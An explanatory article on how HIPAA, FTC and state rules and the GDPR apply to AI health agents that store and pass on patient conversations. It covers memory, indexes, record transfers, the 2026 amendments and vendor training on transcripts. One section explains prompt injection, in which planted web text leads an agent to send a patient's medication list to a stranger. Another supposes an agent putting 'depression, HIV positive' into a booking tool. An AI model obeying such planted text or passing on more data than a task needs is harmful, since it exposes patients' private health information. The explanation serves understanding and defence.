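# How health privacy law applies to AI agents that keep and pass on patient conversations

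## How an AI agent stores and passes on what a patient tells it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read records, search the web, write documents and send messages. People tell these systems a lot about their health. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Many only want a word in a lab report explained. Some agents can now also open a person's hospital record, save notes on what they find for the next conversation, and book the follow-up appointment.

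The main US law covering patients' conversations with AI agents is HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law. HIPAA and the rules made under it apply mainly to health insurers, healthcare providers and the companies that handle records for them. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules and state statutes cover much of what HIPAA leaves out. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in almost every sector. Under any of these laws, an organisation's duties depend partly on what information it holds and why. This can be hard to establish when an AI agent is involved, because one sentence from a patient may end up in half a dozen systems that belong to different companies.

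### One message and its copies

Suppose a patient tells an agent that they have taken HIV medication for six years and have felt depressed since the spring. The patient asks whether a common antidepressant is safe to take with the HIV drugs and whether the agent can book an appointment.

An agent's underlying model normally keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Answering a question does not change its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The software around the model provides continuity by assembling a new block of text, called the prompt, for every reply. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, saved facts about the user, any records or web pages the agent has fetched, and the new message. If an agent seems to remember a patient's HIV medication, its operator has stored text that mentions it and sent that text to the model again.

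The most obvious place an AI agent stores what a patient tells it is the chat history, which the operator keeps so that the user can reread earlier messages. How long the history is kept varies by product. Copilot Health, Microsoft's consumer health assistant, keeps it for 18 months by default, according to *About Copilot Health*.

Many products also have agent memory, which keeps information from earlier conversations and gives it to the model in later ones. Typically the software picks out facts that seem likely to stay true and saves each as a short entry, in this case perhaps that the user takes HIV medication. The entry is stored separately from the chat, so deleting one may not delete the other. Copilot Health keeps a Health Profile, a summary of things the user has asked it to save, such as age, health history and goals. OpenAI creates memories from health conversations but not directly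 from linked medical records. A conversation can quote a record, however, so a diagnosis could presumably reach memory that way. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for an early version of the product, warned that disconnecting a source did not automatically remove information that chats and memories had already taken from it.

A long history will not fit into one prompt, so many agents also build a search index. The software cuts old conversations and documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the numbers. When the patient later asks why they are so tired, the software looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question and adds them to the prompt. The index usually stores the passages as well, so it is another copy of the conversation, which the user cannot see from the chat screen.

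The agent also passes on information when it uses tools. It may query a database or search engine to check the drug interaction, and it fills in a form to book the appointment. The model writes the contents of each request, called its arguments, and can easily include more than the tool needs. A booking system needs a name and a time, but the model might enter "depression, HIV positive" as the reason for the visit. Whoever runs the booking system then has that phrase in its own logs, under its own retention rules. OpenAI noted that once a user enabled an app in the early ChatGPT Health, the app might get relevant context from the conversation and from memories, along with the user's IP address, device type and approximate location.

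Some agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that needs an insurer's approval, for which someone has to find the relevant facts in the patient's record and enter them in the insurer's portal. When an agent does this, the facts end up in both systems and in any screenshots of the work that the operator keeps.

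Patient messages can also end up in safety logs, which are easier to overlook. Operators commonly run automatic filters over conversations to catch misuse and signs that a user is in danger, and these filters may flag a message about depression. Flagged text can go into a separate log that human reviewers can read, and it may stay there after the user deletes the chat.

Subcontractors also hold copies. Consumer products often rely on another company to fetch medical records. OpenAI's January version used b.well, which connects to US providers' records, and Microsoft uses HealthEx, whose network includes more than 50,000 provider organisations. A cloud company may host the data, and if the seller licenses its model from another company, that company receives every prompt. Any of these firms may keep logs, if only to trace faults and send bills.

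Finally, operators keep backups, which are snapshots of whole databases taken at intervals and later overwritten. If the patient deletes the chat on Tuesday, Monday night's backup still contains it until that backup is overwritten. Deletion from live systems can also take time. OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete synced data after a user disconnects a source, and any of that data already in the chat history stays until the user deletes those conversations.

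A product doesn't need to have all of these copies, and an operator can design it to avoid several of them. The copies can also include information about people other than the person typing. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* that medical records often contain information about relatives. Those relatives never agreed to share anything with an AI company. For example, a doctor's note in this patient's file might well mention a partner's HIV status.

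### How planted text can make an agent send data out

The copies described so far are made when the agent works as designed, but prompt injection can make it misbehave. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. An attacker might hide the text in a web page, email, PDF or calendar invitation, sometimes in white on white so that people don't notice it. CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules* lists prompt injection among the risks that health apps share with other generative AI products.

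The weakness arises because a language model receives everything in its prompt as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Special markers show where the developer's instructions end and where a fetched document begins, and training makes the model more likely to obey the developer and the user than the document. That preference is only a statistical tendency learned from examples, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one falls outside what the examples covered. Databases once had a similar problem, with attackers typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data, but current language models have no equivalent separation.

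Better training makes attacks fail more often, but the deeper difficulty is that a useful agent has to act on instructions in documents. A discharge letter may include an instruction to have a blood test in two weeks, and a good agent will offer to book one. An instruction planted by an attacker can have the same grammar. The two differ in who wrote them and whether the patient would want them followed, and the agent may not be able to tell either from the text.

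Planted text can cause a leak only if the agent has access to private information and a way to send it out. In the running example, the agent searches for the drug interaction and opens a web page where an attacker has planted text. The agent treats the text as an instruction, looks up the patient's medication list, and puts the list into a message to an outside address. An agent can also leak data without writing a message, by opening a web link that contains the data, because the site's owner can read every web address that visitors request.

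The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent uses permissions that the patient or the hospital gave it. The access log may therefore show only an authorised system opening a record that it opens every day. Agent memory can also prolong the attack. If the software saves the planted text as a fact about the user, the text will go back into the prompt in later conversations, after the agent has left the web page.

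### Clinical agents and consumer agents

A clinical agent is one run by or for a healthcare provider or health plan. The most familiar kind records the conversation in the consulting room, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. One visit can produce a recording, a transcript, a draft and a final note, but only the final note necessarily belongs in the patient's chart. Microsoft sells a tool of this type, Dragon Copilot. Bruce (2026) reported in *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units* that the company was testing the nursing version beyond general medical and surgical wards in November 2026.

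Other clinical agents answer patients in a hospital's online portal or on the telephone. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) reports that a health system with 3.2 million patient interactions a year saves a minute per call with Amazon Connect Health, Amazon's agent product for providers. The health system has moved 630 hours of work a week from checking callers' identities to helping them. Model companies also sell directly to hospitals. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare comes with audit logs, controls on which staff can see what, and the contract that HIPAA requires, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI added tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records, according to Broderick's *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient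 records* (2026).

A person uses a consumer agent directly under a company's terms of service, without going through a healthcare provider or health plan. Linking a medical record to one is fairly easy because US law now pushes providers to let patients take their data elsewhere. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the 21st Century Cures Act penalises organisations that obstruct access to electronic records and requires standard software connections that let other programs fetch them. The patient signs in to the hospital's portal from within the app and approves the transfer.

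Most of the large products of this kind appeared in 2026. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January and at first gave it to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, which has both a professional and a consumer side, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes. Microsoft announced Copilot Health and opened a waiting list on 12 March (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026), and has since offered a preview to US subscribers of its Microsoft 365 consumer plans. OpenAI began rolling its product out to all adult US users on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT. In release notes of 19 November, OpenAI extended it to Android, the desktop app and Dots, an assistant that can offer reminders without being asked (Faisal, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, 2026).

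Amazon's Health AI is harder to classify. It launched on 21 January in the app of One Medical, Amazon's primary care provider (McGrath, 2026, *Amazon One Medical launches new agentic AI tool*). There it works much like a clinical agent, with access to the patient's existing records, but the company does not automatically add the conversations to the medical record (Fierce Healthcare, *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*). Amazon later opened Health AI to shoppers on its main website (Fierce Healthcare, *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*), where it obtains records through state health information exchanges, the networks providers use to share patient files.

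The consumer products also differ in how far they let health information spread. Copilot Health reads linked records during a conversation without storing them, and keeps its chats separate from the rest of Copilot. ChatGPT Health at first kept information from its health space out of other chats, but OpenAI removed that restriction in July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 70 per cent of testers' health conversations were happening outside the dedicated space, and that a member of OpenAI's product team told reporters people find it hard to separate their health from the rest of their lives. ChatGPT can now draw on linked records in any conversation. It asks first by default, but the user can turn that off. Using the records in any chat is probably more convenient, but it also means that a fact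 from a hospital chart can end up in a chat about restaurants, where the patient may not think to look for it when they want it deleted.

### Three versions of the same conversation

The patient with HIV and depression can have the same conversation in three settings. In version A, the agent is part of a hospital's patient portal, supplied by a vendor under contract, and reads the hospital's own chart. In version B, the patient lives in the United States and has linked their hospital records to a consumer agent. In version C, the patient lives in the EU and uses a general-purpose consumer agent. This patient has typed in the details and uploaded a lab report, because Health in ChatGPT and Copilot Health are open only to people in the United States. In each version, the agent may come across the planted web page and send the medication list, with the mention of depression, to a stranger.

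HIPAA governs version A because it directly binds the hospital as a provider, and the vendor handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Version B falls largely outside HIPAA because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, records mostly lose HIPAA's protection once a patient moves them to a consumer platform. The laws that still apply are the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, its Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies outside HIPAA to report leaks of health records, and state statutes such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Version C comes under the GDPR, which forbids processing health data unless a listed exception applies.

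## When HIPAA covers a conversation with an AI agent

HIPAA protects a conversation with an AI agent only while certain kinds of organisation hold it, and the subject of the conversation matters much less. A message about HIV medication can be protected health information (PHI) when a hospital's agent receives it, but fall outside HIPAA when the same patient types it to the same model at home.

HIPAA has this scope because privacy was not its main purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains that the 1996 Act dealt with the continuity of health insurance and with moving the health system onto standardised electronic transactions. Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if lawmakers did not pass separate privacy legislation in time. The standards HHS wrote bind the organisations that send and process these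 electronic transactions, and the companies that work for them.

### Covered entities, business associates and PHI

Section 160.103 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a covered entity as a health plan, a healthcare clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data from one format to another), or a provider that sends health information electronically in a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. Nearly every hospital qualifies. A therapist who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an insurer may not, so an agent that answers that therapist's patients could be outside HIPAA. A company does not become a covered entity just because people ask its chatbot about their health.

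A business associate is a person or company, outside the covered entity's own workforce, that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on the covered entity's behalf. The work can include billing, data analysis and practice management. Subcontractors also count. If a hospital buys an agent from a vendor that licenses its model from a second company and stores the data with a third, the vendor and the other two companies are normally business associates.

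Protected health information (PHI) is health information that identifies a person, or could reasonably be used to identify them, and that a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse has created or received. It can concern the person's past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care. The definition excludes a few kinds of records, such as the employment records a hospital keeps on its own staff. A chat transcript or an entry in an agent's memory can be PHI, because the definition isn't limited to the medical chart.

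The definition of a business associate includes the words "on behalf of", so most questions about AI agents can be answered by identifying whom the vendor holds the information for. If a nurse pastes a discharge note into an agent that the hospital has licensed, the vendor receives the note on the hospital's behalf, and HIPAA binds both the vendor and the hospital. If the patient downloads the same note and pastes it into a personal account with the same vendor, the vendor holds that copy for the patient and HIPAA does not apply to it, even if both copies are stored in the same data centre.

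Before a vendor handles PHI, the hospital must have a written contract with it, called a business associate agreement. The vendor needs a similar agreement with each subcontractor that handles the information. These contracts require safeguards and incident reporting, and they limit the vendor's own use of the data. A consumer company cannot opt into this system by advertising "HIPAA-compliant" security. It may well follow the same technical standards, but HHS cannot enforce them against it unless it works for a covered entity.

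### How records travel from a hospital to an app

HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs uses and disclosures of health information, gives patients a right to copies of their own records. The right covers the "designated record set", which includes medical and billing records and anything else the organisation uses to make decisions about the patient. Consumer agents obtain hospital records mostly through this right.

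The patient chooses a hospital from a list in the app. The app opens the hospital's sign-in page, so the patient normally gives their password to the hospital, not the app. After verifying the patient's identity, the hospital's system shows the data the app has requested, which may include medications, test results and clinical notes. If the patient approves, the system issues the app an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. The app sends the token with each request, and the hospital's server returns the records. An intermediary such as b.well often handles these exchanges for the app.

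While the records are on the hospital's server, they are PHI, and the hospital has to send them securely. Once a copy reaches a company acting for the patient, HIPAA no longer governs that copy, although it still governs the original. An app can often renew its access token without the patient signing in again, so it may keep receiving new test results for months. Revoking the app's access stops further transfers but does not retrieve the records already sent.

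According to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, HHS treats it as a violation for a hospital to deny a patient access to their records through an app, unless the hospital can show that connecting to the app would endanger its own systems. A hospital that dislikes the app's privacy policy still has to send the records. However, HHS guidance from 2019 says the hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what the app later does with the data, as long as the app does not belong to the hospital or act for it.

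### The November 2026 amendments

On 19 November 2026, HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule that add app transfers to the regulation. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Covered entities then have another 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027. Until then, a hospital can follow the older, slower timetable.

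The amendments add a definition of "personal health application", which Pennic summarises as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic's examples include tools in Medicare's app library and apps that fetch records for individuals over TEFCA, the national network for exchanging health records. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) distinguishes apps that people use primarily for themselves from products that act for a healthcare organisation. Consumer agents that read linked records, such as Health in ChatGPT and Copilot Health, seem to fit the definition. The definition affects what a hospital must do when a patient names such an app, but it does not make the app's maker a business associate.

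A patient's right of access now expressly includes receiving electronic records through one of these apps, if the hospital can produce them in a form the app can use. Kristen Valdes, the chief executive of b.well, called this a "first party request", meaning that the law treats the patient as collecting their own records. Patients have a separate, more limited right to have records sent to somebody else, such as a lawyer. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, a guide for compliance officers, notes that this right covers only information in an electronic health record, and that the hospital may require a written request.

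The deadline for answering an access request falls from 30 days to 15 calendar days. The hospital can take one extension of up to 30 days, but Gayed notes that within the first 15 days it must explain the delay in writing and say when it will finish. Asking the patient to clarify the request does not extend the deadline, according to HIPAA Path. If another law sets a shorter deadline, that one applies. A linked app often gets records within minutes, so the new limit will probably matter most for records that a hospital's automatic connection does not carry, such as older scans.

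Transferring records to a personal health app will be free, and so will viewing or downloading them through a portal. The amendments also replace HHS's earlier guidance that let providers charge a flat fee of up to $6.50 for an electronic copy. In some other cases, hospitals can still charge for copying labour, supplies and postage. Hospitals with a website must post their fees there.

The published summaries do not mention any duty to warn patients that HIPAA will stop protecting the copy they send to an app. HIPAA Path, a compliance directory, advises hospitals to decide for themselves what to tell patients about the limits of the hospital's responsibility after a transfer. This suggests that the rule prescribes no wording, but it is weak evidence that no warning is required, because the advice does not come from HHS. Under the amendments, providers will no longer have to try to get each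 patient's signature acknowledging the notice of privacy practices. However, that notice describes what the hospital does with information, so even a patient who read it closely would learn little about what an app might do.

Checking who is behind a request may be harder. A coalition that included CHIME, an association of health information executives, warned HHS that a hospital must establish who the person is, which record is theirs and whether they authorised this recipient, and that one check rarely establishes all three. Gayed reports that hospitals may not use a verification step that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable. HIPAA Path interprets the rule as giving hospitals more discretion, but adds that the rule does not specifically confirm that a hospital may contact a patient to ask whether they really requested a transfer to a particular app. This uncertainty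 could matter if a hijacked agent makes the request, because the agent may already be signed in as the patient.

### Hard cases

A doctor who pastes patient notes into a personal chatbot account has almost certainly disclosed PHI without permission. The doctor holds the notes as part of the hospital's workforce, and the chatbot company has no business associate agreement with the hospital. HIPAA lets a doctor send the same notes to a specialist for advice without such an agreement, since the specialist is another provider treating the patient, but a chatbot company is not a provider. Deleting the patient's name is rarely enough to de-identify the notes. Under the usual method, the doctor would have to remove 18 types of identifier, including admission dates and record numbers, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient. The doctor could lawfully use the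 same model through a hospital account covered by a business associate agreement.

A hospital's recommendation does not normally bring a consumer agent under HIPAA. In a similar example from HHS's 2016 guidance for developers of health apps, a doctor recommends a diet app, and the patient downloads it and uses it to send the doctor a summary. The developer is not a business associate, because the doctor has not hired it to do anything. In another example, the developer is a business associate because the provider has contracted with it for patient management services, including remote monitoring. An agent with the hospital's logo could fit either example, and the contract between the hospital and the developer would be better evidence of which one applies than the branding.

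HIPAA may cover some conversations with Amazon's Health AI and not others. In the One Medical app, Health AI serves a provider's patients, so the conversations are probably PHI whether or not they reach the medical record. It is less clear whether HIPAA covers the conversations of a shopper who uses Health AI on Amazon's main website and has never been a One Medical patient. That depends on whether Amazon is running the service for One Medical or another provider, or on its own behalf.

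Intermediaries such as b.well may hold two copies of the same record under different rules. If a hospital hires an intermediary to run its patient app, the records in that app are PHI. If the same intermediary also fetches records for a consumer agent at the patient's request, the copy it holds for that purpose is not PHI. Under HHS's 2016 guidance, when a developer makes one version of an app for a health plan and another for the public, HIPAA does not cover the public version as long as the developer keeps the information in the two versions separate. Health Data Management makes a similar point about the new amendments, noting that one technology company can offer different kinds of services.

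Keeping PHI separate from consumer data is harder when software pools all the data it holds about a person. A search index that mixes passages from both sources may return a hospital's PHI in answer to a question in the consumer product. An intermediary therefore needs to label each passage with its source and the contract it arrived under, and to keep that label on any further copies. If it cannot tell the two kinds of data apart, it would be cautious to treat all of the data as PHI.

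Vendors sometimes hold PHI without a signed agreement, perhaps because a hospital department began a trial before its lawyers had seen the contract. HIPAA still applies to the vendor. When HHS revised the rules in 2013, it explained that a company becomes a business associate through the work it does, whether or not it has signed an agreement. Both parties break the rules, the hospital by handing over the data without an agreement and the vendor by handling it. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 to settle HHS's allegation that it had given a vendor the X-rays and related information of 17,300 patients without an agreement.

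A vendor may not know that a customer is sending it PHI, particularly if its terms of service forbid it. Under HHS's guidance on cloud computing, the vendor has a defence if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about the PHI, for instance by signing a business associate agreement or by securely returning or destroying the data. The defence fails if the vendor was unaware because of its own wilful neglect. A company that sells an agent for drafting clinical notes would struggle to argue that it had not expected to receive PHI.

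Zero data retention, a contract term under which the model provider stores nothing after it responds, does not remove the need for an agreement either. HIPAA exempts conduits, such as the postal service and internet providers, which carry information without using it. A model provider processes the text to produce an answer, so it receives PHI even if it deletes the text immediately afterward. The November amendments made a narrow exception to the definition of a business associate for telecommunications relay services, which help deaf and hard-of-hearing people make calls. An AI agent that transcribes a consultation or answers patients for a hospital is not a relay service merely because it handles speech.

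### The dispute over patient-directed transfer

Critics of these transfers say that records lose their protection once they are uploaded, which is largely true of HIPAA. The hospital cannot withhold a record because it distrusts the company. Patients approve the transfer on a permission screen, often while seeking an answer about something worrying, and may reasonably assume that medical privacy rules still apply wherever their records go.

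Supporters point to the harm that inaccessible records cause. Valdes described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease who sees specialists in several states. She attributed an incident in her daughter's care to systems failing to share a contraindication, a reason not to give a particular treatment. Her company earns money by moving records, so she has an interest in the outcome, but families with several providers do face the burden she describes. Hughes reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026) that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, was "convinced" the amendments would enable better data sharing and care coordination.

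Both sides can accept that a patient may have a strong claim to use their own records and still have too little protection when they do. In practice, they disagree about whether to make transfers harder or to regulate the companies that receive the records. Making transfers harder would probably achieve less than critics hope, because a patient can download a PDF from the portal and upload it to any chatbot. It would also inconvenience people with complicated illnesses most, because they have the most records to collect.

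Rules for the recipients would still protect the data after the transfer. FTC and state rules already do some of this, so "vanishes" is too strong if it refers to all legal protection. Johnson (2026), in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*, reported in August that the Senate health committee had sent the full Senate a bill that would go further, creating HIPAA-like rules for data from health apps and wearable devices. Such a law could protect patients without taking away their right to move their records. It would help more if it also covered what people type into a general-purpose chatbot, since a diagnosis mentioned in passing can be as revealing as one in a linked record.

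### Versions A and B of the running example

In version A, the hospital is a covered entity and the vendor that supplies its portal agent is a business associate. The conversation becomes PHI as soon as the vendor receives it, including the remark about feeling depressed since the spring, which may not appear in the chart. HIPAA also covers the copies in the vendor's agent memory, search index, safety logs and backups as long as they can be tied to the patient.

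The agent can send PHI outside this arrangement through its tools even when nobody attacks it. If it enters "depression, HIV positive" in a booking system that another company runs for the hospital, that company needs an agreement too. A web search about whether two drugs interact need not identify anyone, but one that includes the patient's name gives PHI to a search company that has probably not signed an agreement. When the planted web page makes the agent send the medication list to a stranger, HIPAA still governs the hospital and the vendor but places no duties on the stranger.

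In version B, HIPAA does not cover the consumer agent's copy of the records, because the company received it on the patient's behalf. It also does not cover what the patient types, because no provider or health plan has received it. HIPAA would apply if the hospital had hired the company to provide the agent to its patients, because the company would then be holding the conversation for the hospital.

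Information can also become covered by HIPAA when a hospital receives it. If the consumer agent in version B books the appointment and tells the hospital that the patient is depressed, the hospital's copy of that message is PHI as soon as it arrives, but HIPAA still doesn't cover the agent's copy.

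## What a hospital's AI vendor may do with patient conversations

A hospital's AI vendor may use patient conversations to do the hospital's work, usually without asking the patient. In version A of the running example, the vendor can store the message about HIV medication and depression, send it to a model and check the answer for errors. The vendor has much less freedom to use the message for its own purposes, such as training a model to sell to other hospitals. The Privacy Rule sets some of these limits, and the vendor's contract with the hospital sets the rest.

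### Treatment, payment and operations

A hospital can use PHI without the patient's written permission for treatment, payment and health care operations. *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines treatment as providing, coordinating or managing care, including consultations and referrals between providers. When the portal agent reads the patient's chart to check whether an antidepressant is safe with HIV drugs, the hospital is using PHI for treatment. Payment includes billing, checking insurance coverage and getting an insurer's approval in advance, so it would cover an agent that sends an insurer the facts supporting an MRI scan.

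Health care operations are the activities that keep the hospital running, such as quality assessment, staff training, audits, business planning and customer service. A nurse manager who reads the agent's conversations to look for unsafe answers is doing quality assessment. The vendor can do this review for the hospital if the contract allows it.

Most commercial uses outside these categories, such as marketing, need the patient's authorisation, a signed form that describes the information, who will receive it and why. A hospital can suggest a treatment to a patient without authorisation, but generally not if the maker of the treatment pays for the suggestion. If a drug company paid the hospital to have its portal agent recommend a particular antidepressant, the hospital would need this patient's authorisation first.

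Patients have little control over uses within the three categories. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a note from the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that a patient may ask a hospital to keep their information out of AI tools, but the hospital can generally refuse. If it agrees, it must follow the restriction, although it can later end the agreement for information it gets after that point.

### The contracts between hospital, vendor and model provider

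Section 164.504(e) of the HIPAA rules specifies what a business associate agreement must contain. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) breaks the requirements into ten terms, and the table shows how each one applies to an agent that talks to patients.

| The agreement must | Effect on a patient-facing agent |
|---|---|
| State the permitted and required uses and disclosures of PHI | Settles whether the vendor may, for instance, test new versions on old transcripts |
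| Forbid other uses and disclosures, unless the law requires them | The vendor cannot add a purpose by changing its own privacy policy |
| Require safeguards, including compliance with HIPAA's Security Rule | Covers agent memory, search indexes and logs as well as the chat |
| Require the vendor to report uses and disclosures outside the agreement, including breaches | The vendor must tell the hospital if it learns that planted text made the agent send out a medication list |
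| Require the vendor to help with patients' requests for copies, corrections and lists of disclosures | The vendor needs a way to find one patient's records |
| Hold the vendor to the Privacy Rule when it performs the hospital's own duties under that rule | Applies if the agent handles patients' requests for their records |
| Open the vendor's relevant practices and records to HHS | Investigators can examine how the vendor handled the conversations |
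| Require the return or destruction of PHI when the agreement ends, if feasible | Covers PHI that the agent created as well as PHI it received |
| Bind subcontractors to the same restrictions | Covers the model provider and the cloud host |
| Let the hospital end the agreement if the vendor violates a material term | A serious misuse of transcripts can cost the vendor the contract |

The wording of the first term matters most. HHS's sample lets the parties list the permitted purposes or refer to whatever a separate service agreement requires the vendor to do. The second option is convenient, but the service agreement may describe the product so broadly that "improving the service" looks like part of it. A hospital that wants to prevent training on its patients' conversations would do better to prohibit it in the business associate agreement. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National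 HIPAA Summit* (2026) suggests restricting the use of PHI to train or improve models without appropriate authorisation, and giving hospitals the right to audit vendors.

Each company in the chain signs an agreement with the next, so the hospital does not have to contract with all of them. According to HHS commentary reproduced by the law firm Bricker Graydon, each business associate is responsible for obtaining assurances from its own subcontractors.

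A company lower in the chain cannot have wider rights over the data than the company above it. If the hospital's agreement forbids training on the data, the vendor cannot accept a model provider's standard terms that allow it. But the hospital may never see those terms, so it could miss the conflict. Under the official text from the Government Publishing Office (GPO (2018)), a vendor that knows of a pattern of serious violations by a subcontractor must take reasonable steps to stop them. If those steps fail, the vendor must end the contract where feasible.

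The chain of agreements can also break by accident because, as Holland & Hart point out, an agreement may cover one version of a product and not another. A vendor's engineer who tests a new feature on real transcripts through an ordinary developer account could therefore disclose PHI unlawfully, even though the company receiving it already has a valid agreement for the main product.

### Training and product improvement

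The Privacy Rule has no special category for training AI. Training adjusts a model's parameters using examples, which might be transcripts paired with the notes doctors signed. Product improvement is a broader term that can also include reading conversations to find faults or using them to test a new version. Whether HIPAA permits either activity depends largely on whether it serves the hospital's purposes or the vendor's.

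If the portal agent keeps confusing two HIV drugs with similar names, the vendor might study the hospital's transcripts and correct the hospital's version of the agent. That improves the quality of the hospital's service. The vendor serves its own purpose, however, if it uses the same transcripts to train a general model for sale to other customers. The hospital might benefit from the next version, but so would hospitals that contributed no data, so this benefit is a weak basis for treating the training as part of this hospital's operations.

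A vendor might argue that it needs to learn from mistakes across all its customers to run a safe product. HIPAA partly allows this through data aggregation, in which a business associate combines PHI from several covered entities to produce analyses for their health care operations. Under a suitable contract, a vendor could compare how often doctors at twenty hospitals correct the agent's drafts and give each hospital the results. A commercial model is harder to fit into this exception because the vendor would keep using it to serve customers whose data were never part of the analysis.

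HIPAA also lets a contract permit uses for the vendor's "proper management and administration", a phrase that section 164.501 does not define. Keeping accounts and investigating a system failure seem to fall within it. If the phrase also covered product development, as a vendor could argue, it would put few limits on the vendor's own uses, because almost anything profitable helps to run a company. A vendor that trains on identifiable conversations under this clause is taking a considerable legal risk. A clearer contract would not necessarily remove that risk, because a business associate agreement does not expand the uses HIPAA permits, as Holland & Hart note.

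A study whose primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge counts as research rather than quality assessment, and generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. If the vendor offers the hospital a discount in return for PHI, the arrangement may be a sale of PHI, which usually requires the patient's authorisation, including a statement that the hospital is receiving payment.

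Tapping "yes" when an app asks to record a visit would rarely count as authorisation for training. A valid form must include, among other things, an expiry date or event and an explanation of how to revoke it. The hospital also cannot normally refuse to treat a patient who declines to sign. If a patient later revokes a valid authorisation, the vendor may have no reliable way to remove the conversation's influence from the trained model.

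*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The plaintiffs allege that recordings went to servers run by Abridge, which makes a tool that records visits and drafts notes, and that Abridge used them to improve its products. They also say the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If Abridge did use the conversations, whether HIPAA allowed it could depend on the contract and on whether the company de-identified them first.

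### De-identifying a conversation

Once a company has properly de-identified a conversation, HIPAA no longer restricts what the company does with it. The company can train on the text without authorisation and keep it indefinitely, unless a contract or another law prevents it. But de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI. A hospital can do this as part of its operations, while a vendor needs permission in its contract.

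The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two methods for de-identifying data. The usual one, called safe harbour, combines the list of 18 identifiers with the actual-knowledge test. HHS explains that under the other, expert determination, a qualified expert analyses the data and concludes that the risk of identification is "very small", taking into account other reasonably available information. An expert can sometimes approve data that still include full dates or small areas, but must document the analysis.

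Both methods are easier to apply to a database than to a conversation. In a database, software can delete the column of birth dates. In a conversation, an identifying detail can turn up anywhere. Suppose the patient in version A writes this invented message:

> This is Dana Whitlock. I've been on HIV medicine since 4 March 2020, and I've felt low since my brother's funeral in April. He was the sheriff of Alder County and it was all over the news. I skipper the island ferry, so I can't take anything that makes me drowsy. My number is 555-0142.

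A program that looks for names, exact dates, places and telephone numbers might produce this version:

> This is [name]. I've been on HIV medicine since 2020, and I've felt low since my brother's funeral in [date]. He was the sheriff of [place] and it was all over the news. I skipper the island ferry, so I can't take anything that makes me drowsy. My number is [phone].

The program can leave "2020" in because the safe harbour method allows years. It has removed the obvious identifiers, but a reader could still learn a named person's HIV status by searching for news of a sheriff's death, finding the obituary and looking for a sibling who works on a ferry.

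This version probably does not meet the safe harbour standard. The last of the 18 types covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and being the ferry's skipper could be a unique characteristic. A reviewer who recognised the sheriff's family would also know that the text identified someone. The vendor could delete the sentences about the brother and the ferry, but it would lose the likely cause of the low mood and the reason drowsiness matters, which are the sort of details a clinical agent needs to learn to notice.

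When a conversation is spoken, transcription software might write "wit lock" for Whitlock, and a program looking for surnames could miss it. The list of identifiers also includes voice prints, so a vendor would struggle to treat an unaltered recording as de-identified. Agent memory can also make patients easier to identify, because it connects details mentioned months apart that might reveal who a patient is only when taken together.

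Expert determination suits conversations better than the safe harbor method because an expert can consider how details combine to identify a patient. The expert still has to estimate how often such details remain in a collection too large to read in full. A vendor's statement that it trains only on de-identified data is therefore more informative if the vendor also names the method and reports the results of checks on a sample.

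### Keeping, inspecting and deleting transcripts

HIPAA sets no general period for keeping medical records. State laws and other rules set those periods, which vary. HIPAA does require compliance documents, such as privacy policies and security risk analyses, to be kept for six years, and people sometimes mistake this for a rule about patient charts.

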